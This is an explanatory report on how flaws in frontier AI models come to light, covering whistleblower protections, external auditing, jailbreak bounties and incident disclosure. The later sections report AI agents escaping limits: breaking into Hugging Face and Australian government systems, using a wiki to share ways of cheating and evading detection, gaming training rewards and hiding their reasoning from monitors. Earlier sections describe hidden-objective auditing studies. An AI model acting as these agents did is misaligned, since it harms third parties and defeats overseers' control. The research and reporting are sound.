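Employees of an AI developer can see unpublished test results, training records, and reports of what went wrong in internal use. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) lists misconduct that people who test a model are well placed to notice. A developer might publish only the favourable results, design a test that understates what the model can do, mislead a regulator, or release a model despite signs of serious risk. The list concerns outside testers, but employees who run the same tests could notice the same things.

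A dangerous flaw in an AI model is harder to recognise than a false invoice. If a model deceives its testers in 3 of 1,000 trials, one researcher may see a serious danger while another may blame a badly worded question. WorldCom's entries broke a clear accounting rule, so KPMG could reject them quickly. No equally settled rule defines how much deception makes a model too dangerous to release, so a manager can honestly disagree with a worried researcher.

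### Equity, secrecy and dangers that break no law

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million of equity he had already earned by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

A WorldCom employee who owned shares could sell them on any trading day, whatever his managers thought of him. Employees of a private AI company often have to wait for the company to organise a sale, and it can set conditions for taking part. An employee who angers managers may therefore lose savings as well as a salary.

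In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because those laws protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks the employees feared did not involve any. For example, a researcher who thinks a model could help someone build a weapon may not be able to name a rule that the developer has broken.

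The Government Accountability Office found that sweeping confidentiality agreements deter reports because employees do not know that the agreements are unenforceable, according to Sayidali and colleagues. They also describe how OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Her former colleagues may not be able to tell who is right any better than outsiders can, so they have to guess what would happen if they objected too.

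### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) quotes the company as saying they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". After the three published their letter, OpenAI called the matter a breach of trust. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company denied the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. OpenAI gave no details of what the researchers had done.

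The researchers describe three different accusations. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. OpenAI had asked METR to investigate how its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) gives Korbak's and Wang's accounts of what OpenAI told them. Balesni's account is from *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article by supporters of AI whistleblowers.

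| Researcher | OpenAI's reason, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the rules for the investigation |
| Wang | She had accessed an executive's e-mail | She had access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and reported within minutes that she had opened a sensitive message by accident |
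| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He was working on an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning monitorable, and had discussed it with board members and senior executives |

All three deny leaking to The Information, a technology news site that reported on 1 September concerns about monitoring Astra. They say the article damaged their work on limits that several companies would accept.

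This evidence doesn't settle the dispute. The researchers' account is detailed, but they are defending their reputations. OpenAI's account is too general to check, although a company may have good reasons not to publish details about former staff or the information it wants to protect. The three researchers say they were doing their jobs and had not set out to expose a concealed flaw, so they don't clearly count as whistleblowers.

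The dismissals could still deter whistleblowers. Korbak and colleagues say that people they used to work with are now afraid to speak. Nobody has measured this effect. But if a researcher can lose his job over conversations with an evaluator that the company invited, an employee who knows a real secret has reason to be careful.

### General warnings and specific facts

Jacob Coxon, who had helped train models at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, announced his resignation on 8 September 2026. He accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. He also said the companies should not be making such decisions alone.

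Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making models pursue the aims people intend, publicly replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling AI far more capable than people. So Coxon had not revealed anything that Anthropic was hiding.

Coxon's warning still reached legislators. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes a House Democrat who wanted Congress to act urgently. *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the city council's speaker asked him to testify while the council was considering a package of AI bills. A general warning can persuade legislators that a whole industry needs rules, but an inspector can't use it to decide which model to examine.

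David Robinson, who had led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, made a slightly more specific criticism when he explained his resignation in The Atlantic on 3 October. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI's rush from launch to launch left too little room for care. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his view that releasing models and then fixing the problems "guarantees periodic failures". OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures. Robinson's opinion deserves weight because he knew the launch process well, but the failure he pointed to, the Hugging Face breach, was already public.

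*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who said many employees of the two companies no longer believed that the most powerful internal models could be released safely. They also said that some models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

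Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. It had already delayed training one recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. In the replies Mills reports, neither company denies that employees have these fears.

With so many sources, one resentful employee is unlikely to have invented the story. Someone with access could also test for misleading reasoning. But Mills does not report which model produced it, in which test or how often. The articles that exposed Theranos and Wirecard made specific claims that others could check. An equally useful AI story would describe the test, the result and what managers decided when they saw it. The September article about Astra came closer because it concerned a specific weakness in a specific model.

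### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train the largest AI models. It protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their manager or a colleague in a similar role with authority to investigate.

The report must concern either a violation of SB 53's safety rules or a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A developer may not retaliate for such a report or adopt a contract that prevents one. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

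SB 53 probably would not have protected Coxon, because he trained models and was not responsible for safety incidents. It might not even protect a safety researcher who reported a flaw likely to kill ten people, unless the company had also broken a law.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a broader federal bill in May 2025. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The protections were still a proposal in August, when Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to strengthen them.

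The text of the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role. They could report to a regulator, the attorney general, Congress, or someone at the company with authority to act. The bill covers three kinds of problem:

- a violation of federal law connected with AI
- a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology
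- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security

The bill sets no minimum number of deaths. An employee who proves retaliation could get their job back, with double back pay, damages and legal costs. Employees could not waive these rights by contract.

Gitau and colleagues support the bill but object to its wording about failing to respond appropriately. They argue that an employee would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to a token effort. They may overstate the burden, because the bill protects anyone who reasonably believes a violation has occurred. But an employee at a large company may not know what other teams have done about a danger.

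The bill would stop companies from enforcing confidentiality agreements against protected reports, but it would not penalise them for asking staff to sign such agreements. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 treats the agreement itself as a violation, so the agency can act before anyone risks speaking up. The bill also does not expressly protect an employee's immigration status. One of the WorldCom employees who helped with the false entries had feared losing that status.

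It is also unclear whether the bill covers lost equity. Suppose a researcher earns $300,000 a year and holds $2 million of equity. Her employer dismisses her for reporting a danger and cancels the equity, and she wins her case after a year without pay. Double back pay gives her $600,000. If the court doesn't compensate her for the equity, she is $1.7 million worse off than if she had stayed silent, before interest and any other damages.

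Gitau and colleagues also want the bill to protect outside testers, and people who go public when other routes fail or the danger is urgent. As written, the bill does not list outside evaluators among the people an employee can report to, so it might not have protected Korbak for what he told METR, even if his account is right.

European Union rules go further on some of these points. Since August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has extended the 2019 whistleblower directive to violations of the act. The directive also protects contractors, job applicants and suppliers' staff. People can go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent, and an employer accused of retaliation must prove it had another reason. The directive covers only violations of law, but the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce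 serious risks, so ignoring a known danger can itself be a violation.

### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

A regulator can obtain documents that employees may not dare to leak. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices in the United States, confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had sent Anthropic and OpenAI subpoenas, which are legal orders to supply evidence. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later in October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

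The FTC's demands for information could reveal that a company had called a model safe when its own tests suggested otherwise. They can't uncover a flaw that nobody at the company has noticed. The FTC's staff must also understand what they receive, which the SEC's staff failed to do with Madoff. An insider who told the FTC which test results to request could prevent a similar mistake.

### Who would pay an AI whistleblower

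Employees of AI developers have good access to evidence, and many seem willing to talk, judging by the number who spoke to Axios. They have less reason to hand over a document that proves a particular flaw, since that is riskier than giving a general warning and usually brings no reward. SB 53 and the Senate bill offer no rewards, and the EU directive does not require them. Rewards may explain why employees exposed a much larger share of frauds in American health care than in other industries.

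Existing reward schemes cover only some AI flaws. An employee could seek an SEC award if the company had misled investors about a known danger. This is more realistic at Anthropic since it went public, which Mills mentions in her November report. An employee could bring a qui tam suit if a developer had lied about failed tests to sell a model to the government. Neither scheme would pay someone who reported a danger that broke no law, because both pay a share of the money recovered from the wrongdoer. Congress could create a fixed payment for evidence of a serious flaw, but someone would have to decide which flaws were serious enough.

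Anthropic's listing also allows short sellers to bet against it and profit from publicising a flaw. They would need inside evidence to expose many of the important flaws, and an employee who sold them that evidence could break insider trading rules.

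## Outside testing of AI models and rewards for finding flaws

To find an unknown flaw before it causes harm, someone has to examine the model. The examiner may be an academic, a curious customer or an *external evaluator* (an organisation outside the developer that tests its models). How much they can learn depends partly on what the developer lets them see.

### Three levels of access

Anyone can send prompts to a released model and study its answers. This works well for flaws that appear often. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one of every 10,000 ordinary conversations. A tester who tries 1,000 such conversations has about a 10% chance of seeing the flaw, and would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance. Testers can do much better if they guess which situations cause the problem, but to guess they need some idea of what the flaw is.

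Training data and internal records can show testers what to ask a model about. For example, if the data contain thousands of documents praising one country's foreign policy, a tester knows to ask about that policy.

The third level is the model's internal workings. As a language model computes an answer, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers use tools such as sparse autoencoders to break these into patterns, some of which correspond to recognisable ideas like government regulation. A pattern may be active even when the idea does not appear in the answer.

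Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much access to a model's internals helps auditors. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied the information each received, the number of queries it could make and its size. Extra queries and a larger auditor helped more than access to the internals when estimating whether a model treated two groups differently. Access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had replaced a model's real response with another one. For detecting lies by four language models, one layer of activations gave most of the benefit. But these auditors learned from labelled examples of lies and honest answers, and such examples don't exist for flaws that nobody has noticed.

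### The hidden-objective experiment

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a study led by Anthropic, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a model a secret goal and asked other researchers to find it. The goal was to do whatever reward models rate highly, even when users would not want it. Developers often use a reward model to score another model's answers during training. This method has a known weakness, which is that if the reward model makes systematic mistakes, the model in training can earn higher scores by exploiting them.

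The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these mistakes. The model also began to exploit mistakes it had only read about, which suggests that it had learned the general goal rather than a set of separate habits. Finally, they trained it not to reveal the goal when questioned.

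Four teams that knew nothing about this training had three days to investigate. Three had the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data. The fourth could only send prompts. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) notes that three of the four teams found the goal, and Goyal and colleagues note that the team limited to prompts did not.

The successful teams searched the training data, examined activations with sparse autoencoders, and tried unusual prompts. One technique was to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The model had learned to hide its goal when answering as an assistant, but not when writing as a user.

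The experiment is good evidence that outsiders can find a model's hidden goal, but weaker evidence about how much access they need. Even if access made no difference, there was a one-in-four chance that the only team to fail would be the prompt-only team. The experiment also can't separate the value of the weights from that of the training data, because the other three teams had both.

### Auditing 56 models

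Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues instead used an AI investigator that could start afresh each time, built on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained 56 versions of a model released by Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests. Half the versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each version not to admit its behaviour.

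The investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and reports from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Chat and a tool that alters activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
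| Chat and many replies whose opening words the tool had chosen | 51.6% |
| Chat and many messages written by the model as the user | 53.2% |
| Chat and many continuations of plain text | 58.0% |

The three best tools did not need access to the model's internals, but some needed more control over the input than a public chat window allows. One hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally. The investigator rarely found it by chatting with the model. Another tool had the model write many user messages, and some of the imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic. With that tool, the investigator found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

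Tools that examined or altered a model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training. With the stronger concealment training, the tools lowered it by three to four percentage points. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had made the models, averaging 51.3% across the tools for the easiest group and 22.2% for the hardest.

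These results seem to contradict the hidden-objective experiment, in which only the teams with deeper access succeeded. But none of the tools gave the investigator the training data, and it often used its tools badly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered a simple tool for continuing plain text, the investigator never tried it. A more capable investigator might learn more from the model's internals.

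The success rates don't show how often the method would wrongly flag a sound model. The investigator had ten guesses and the information that every model had a planted behaviour. As with the M-score for company accounts, the hit rate is hard to interpret without the false positive rate.

### Why planted flaws may be easier to find

A researcher who plants a flaw can describe it in a sentence, so everyone can agree when a tester has found it. A flaw that arises by accident during training may have no such description. It may also come from a combination of examples that look harmless separately, so searching the data for suspicious documents would not help. In the hidden-objective experiment, by contrast, the data contained documents that described the mistakes the model exploited.

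Planted behaviours may also leave clearer traces inside the model. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that training a model on a narrow subject changes a small part of its activations in ways researchers can interpret. They warn that a natural flaw may be more spread out. However, their models were trained to resist questions, which may not be true of a model with an accidental flaw. Success rates for natural flaws are therefore uncertain, but probably lower than in their study.

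### Model outputs compared with company accounts

A released AI model gives outsiders better evidence than a company's accounts do in one respect, because outsiders can test the model directly and others can check the result by sending the same prompts. Managers write a company's accounts, and investors can't repeat the transactions behind them.

But there is no standard record, like a company's yearly accounts, for comparing AI developers. California's SB 53 requires the largest ones to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments but does not prescribe a common set of tests. A developer can also change a model between two tests, and even an unchanged model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Invented profit leaves a trace elsewhere in a company's accounts, but a model can give a dangerous answer to one question without any sign of it in its answers to others.

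Recent models can often recognise that a conversation is a test, and sometimes behave better when they do. A good result may show only how the model acts when it recognises a test. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic but can't easily tell whether they have succeeded. Some models may also deliberately do badly to hide their abilities. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another auditing game in which testers who could only send prompts failed to identify models trained to do this.

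### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Evaluators normally get deeper access by private contract with the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says these contracts are individually negotiated and rarely public, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the evaluators' work. It also reports that British and American government testers have found safety problems that developers fixed before release.

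A developer can also refuse outside testing. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British institute. In the United States, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes government testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that the government keeps its framework secret, so outsiders can't judge how strict this testing is. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that officials at the government's testing centre were asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

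*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that the non-profit METR takes no money from the leading developers, although METR says they have given it free access to their models. It can still have personal ties to them. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face breach is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR said he joined after the investigation ended.

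That investigation shows how a developer can limit what evaluators learn. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

Outside testers can get better terms. For a separate report on the risks of AI agents inside companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' reasoning. The companies could decide which non-public evidence the report disclosed, but METR says they had no editorial control.

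In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it would embed evaluators from Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), it promises them access comparable to an employee's, so they could watch models during training and speak to staff. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Such access could expose a flaw that nobody would find by testing the finished model.

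But Anthropic chooses and pays this evaluator, much as the factories in Gujarat chose and paid the auditors who understated their pollution. Accenture also has other business with Anthropic to protect. In December 2025 Anthropic announced a joint business group with the firm and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges the problem and has said pooled or government funding would be better.

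An evaluator that finds a flaw must also be free to publish it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon made a similar promise. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said both companies had sought significant control over publication because they feared losing trade secrets. Information essential for judging a model's risk can also be a trade secret.

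Both companies disputed parts of this account. According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic said its established evaluators decide what to publish, but that it reviews and signs off reports by new ones. OpenAI said it removes confidential details without approving whole reports, and lets evaluators tell readers when it has made large cuts.

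### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release.
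2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord's structure resembles how listed companies check their accounts, with internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee. The law requires listed companies to have their accounts audited, whereas the accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes a passage saying it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law.

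Under the accord, the external auditor checks the company's controls. An auditor could truthfully confirm that a developer runs every planned test and still miss a flaw that none of those tests covers. The auditor also reports to the board, so the public might not hear about a failure.

Brundage and colleagues go further. They want auditors to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and they want a body modelled on the PCAOB to supervise auditors. They define four levels of assurance, and current practice reaches only the first. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the researchers say nobody can yet carry out an audit at the top two levels.

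### Testers without a contract

Independent researchers who find a flaw may not know whom to tell, and may have broken the developer's terms of use while looking for it. A researcher who tries to get weapons instructions from a model looks much like a person who wants to build a weapon. The developer can close the researcher's account or threaten to sue.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes that researchers report flaws on a standard form, so that developers can reproduce and rank them. Developers would accept reports about a wide range of flaws and promise not to punish people who follow set rules for good-faith testing. A coordinating centre would pass each report to everyone it affects, since a prompt that defeats one company's model often works on others. Brundage and colleagues also support legal protection for testers who follow established practices.

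These changes would remove some of the risk of reporting a flaw, but would not pay anyone to look for one.

### Betting against an AI developer

Short sellers pay for their own research if they expect a company's share price to fall. This can work for an AI flaw only if the developer's shares are listed, the short seller has evidence to show others, and the news lowers the price.

Anthropic's filing to go public in October 2026 addressed the first condition, having listed shares, for a company whose main business is AI models. Alphabet and Meta already had listed shares, but most of their revenue comes from advertising, so a flaw in one model might hardly affect their value.

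The second condition is easy to meet if the flaw appears in a released model, because a short seller can publish the prompts and let readers try them. Those prompts are better evidence than most short sellers have about a company's accounts. Flaws in unreleased models are harder to bet on, because an evaluator with privileged access would probably break its contract by trading on what it found.

The third condition is the hardest to meet. In February 2023 Alphabet's shares fell by nearly 8% in a day after an advertisement showed its chatbot Bard making a mistake about a telescope. Anyone could check the mistake, and it cast doubt on whether Google could compete in AI, although a rival product from Microsoft was also in the news. But a flaw that endangers the public may cost investors little. If it cost a company worth $1 trillion about $1 billion in lost sales and legal bills, and the shares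 fell by the same 0.1%, an investor who had shorted $10 million of the shares would make $10,000, before the fee for borrowing them. A demonstration that a model can break into computers might even raise the share price, if investors saw it as proof of the model's ability.

A fall in the share price may also put little pressure on managers. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Anthropic's filing gives public shareholders almost no control. A trust elects most of the board, and the founders' company has 50.1% of the vote on nearly everything else.

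### Bounties

A developer can instead offer a bounty, a fixed payment to anyone who finds a specified kind of flaw. The payment does not depend on a share price, so bounties also work for private companies. In 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI offered up to $25,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards on a range of forbidden questions.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives some evidence of what bounties achieve. In the first trial, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking a prototype safeguard for rewards of up to $15,000, and none found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic then opened an improved version to the public for a week in February 2025. Four people got past all eight levels of questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. More people took part in the second trial, but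 that can't be the only explanation for the different result, because the safeguards also differed. The first had blocked so many harmless requests that it was impractical.

The payments are small next to the SEC's average whistleblower award, though a tester risks much less than an employee who reports an employer. The developer also decides which flaws qualify and may require the finder to keep quiet about them. Most importantly, the bounties for jailbreaks paid people to defeat a safeguard against a danger that the company had already identified. A bounty for any serious flaw would cover more, but the developer would then have to judge each claim and would have a financial reason to call the flaw minor.

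### Models that report on themselves

Developers might also get information from the model itself, which could act like an inside witness. *Split Personality Training* (2026) summarises several attempts to do this. In one, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write a separate "confession" after each answer, stating whether it had followed its instructions. They rewarded the confession only for honesty and did not let it affect the answer's score, so the model was not penalised for admitting a fault. In another, researchers trained models to admit simple factual mistakes, and the models also became more likely to admit hidden goals.

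OpenAI reported that in tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in only 4.4% of cases on average. This appears to be a share of all answers, which makes the method look better than a share of only the bad answers would. If the model misbehaved in 20% of answers, for example, it concealed or overlooked more than a fifth of its misbehaviour.

A model can only report misbehaviour it can recognise. If it gives dangerous advice because it has learned something false, it may mistakenly report that it did nothing wrong. Training can also suppress these reports. The models in AuditBench often disclosed their hidden behaviours when asked, until Sheshadri and colleagues trained them not to. A developer could accidentally do the same by rewarding answers that make the model look safe.

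Confessions can also be false. When Sheshadri and colleagues altered activations to make models more honest, the models often reported faults they did not have. The investigator followed these false leads, which helps explain why it did worse with this tool than with ordinary chat. Someone therefore has to check each confession against the model's behaviour, as a reporter checks a source's story against documents. The developer would normally see the confession first and could keep it private.

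## Incidents that reveal flaws in AI systems

Evaluators can test a model only in situations that someone has thought of. Once in use, the model encounters many others, and it sometimes causes harm that exposes a flaw nobody was looking for. In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of its models' hacking ability, the models broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for answers to the test. They were running as agents, meaning they carried out long tasks without a person directing each step. Hugging Face, OpenAI, outside researchers and the press each discovered a different part of what had happened.

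### Who noticed the breach

Hugging Face found the intrusion first. It announced on 16 July, in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), that its staff had detected the intrusion earlier that week with the help of a language model that sorts security alerts. From a log of more than 17,000 events, they worked out that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack, but they could not tell which model the agents used.

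At that point OpenAI did not know either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about OpenAI's network led its staff to the agents. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials and found one of OpenAI's server names in its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as how OpenAI learned that it was responsible.

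OpenAI announced its role the next day, writing that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally" (OpenAI, 2026). This is true of the activity on OpenAI's network, but Hugging Face had already found, stopped and announced the breach of its own servers. CTech cites a Reuters report that OpenAI learned of the intrusion only after Hugging Face's announcement, and notes that OpenAI called the report inaccurate without specifying which details it disputed. OpenAI's own dates support Reuters on the order of events.

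### Warnings inside OpenAI

In its August technical report, OpenAI revealed that its staff had seen signs of trouble more than six weeks before the breach. In late May an internal team noticed that an agent was using a shared system as a message board and that agents had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June on-call staff traced an alert from a monitoring tool to the agents but decided that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal system. They shut that system down, and testing resumed on 7 July. The agents got into Hugging Face's servers four days later.

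OpenAI conceded that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It said the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. General Motors had a similar problem with its ignition switch. Part of the flaw at OpenAI was known in June, when an employee could have reported that agents were escaping their limits.

Other problems came to light only because the breach led OpenAI to search the records of its models' reasoning during training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents cheated in increasingly complex ways during one training run, and that training rewarded some of them for it. Agents also rarely gave up on hopeless tasks. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed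 on the message board.

The breach may have led other developers to check their own tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Anthropic admitted that monitoring its test logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

### Incidents that outsiders found

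On 4 September Reuters published Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. Researchers including Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, had searched the internet for traces of unauthorised agents and in late August found more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki, a German site for programmers that anyone can edit. Agents had used the site to share ways of cheating on tasks and avoiding detection. Its moderator had begun deleting the pages in June, apparently without connecting them to OpenAI.

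Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks. Four said that some people at the company, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged one. The company confirmed the incident the day after the Reuters article appeared, but Nolan (2026) notes in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that it did not say when it had learned of it.

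On 16 September Reuters reported that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, had traced the OpenAI agents' probing of Hugging Face back to 13 May. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a reprint of that story, describes evidence that the agents had taken over two users' accounts and sent unusual files to Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI replied that its August report had covered the 13 May event. The report mentioned one stolen credential, but other researchers who reviewed the evidence thought the probing went further. Neither they nor OpenAI found that the probing had led to the July breach.

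| Incident | When it happened | Who found it first | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing of Hugging Face | 13 May | OpenAI found part of it, and Wiedermann-Moeller found more in September | OpenAI's report of 26 August, then Reuters on 16 September |
| German wiki | From May, for about two months | OpenAI, according to Reuters' sources, then Von Arx and colleagues in late August | Reuters, 4 September |
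| Australian government systems | 18 June | OpenAI, in mid-August | The Australian government, late September |
| Breach of Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, within days | Hugging Face on 16 July, then OpenAI on 21 July |

Outsiders could find the wiki posts because they were on a public site. About half the accounts had names that suggested a link with OpenAI, which made the source easier to guess. The Australian incident left no public evidence, and OpenAI found it by reviewing its own records, so the outside searches are unlikely to be complete. Reuters quotes Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI, who counted 18 more sites that agents had used and thought it "almost certain" there was more to find.

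### What OpenAI said about the delays

In the Australian case, OpenAI e-mailed the government 84 days after the intrusion. According to the dates in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI took about two months to notice the intrusion and almost four more weeks to tell the government. OpenAI said it had waited so that it could finish investigating and give the agencies full details, but conceded that it should have shared its initial findings earlier. The government was not quick either, as its health agency read the e-mail on 11 September but did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September.

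In discussing the wiki, OpenAI argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing cases in which a model behaves in unintended ways but causes no security breach. It published its own rules on 16 September. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company promised to disclose simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases involving third parties will take longer, so the victims of another Hugging Face breach might still have to wait.

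OpenAI disclosed six more incidents that day, the earliest from October 2025. In one, a model searched for other people's exposed passwords for online services, then made up earnings data when it could not find the real figures. US Senator Blumenthal (2026) had just demanded a full list of such incidents. His letter quotes an OpenAI employee who told Time magazine that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while".

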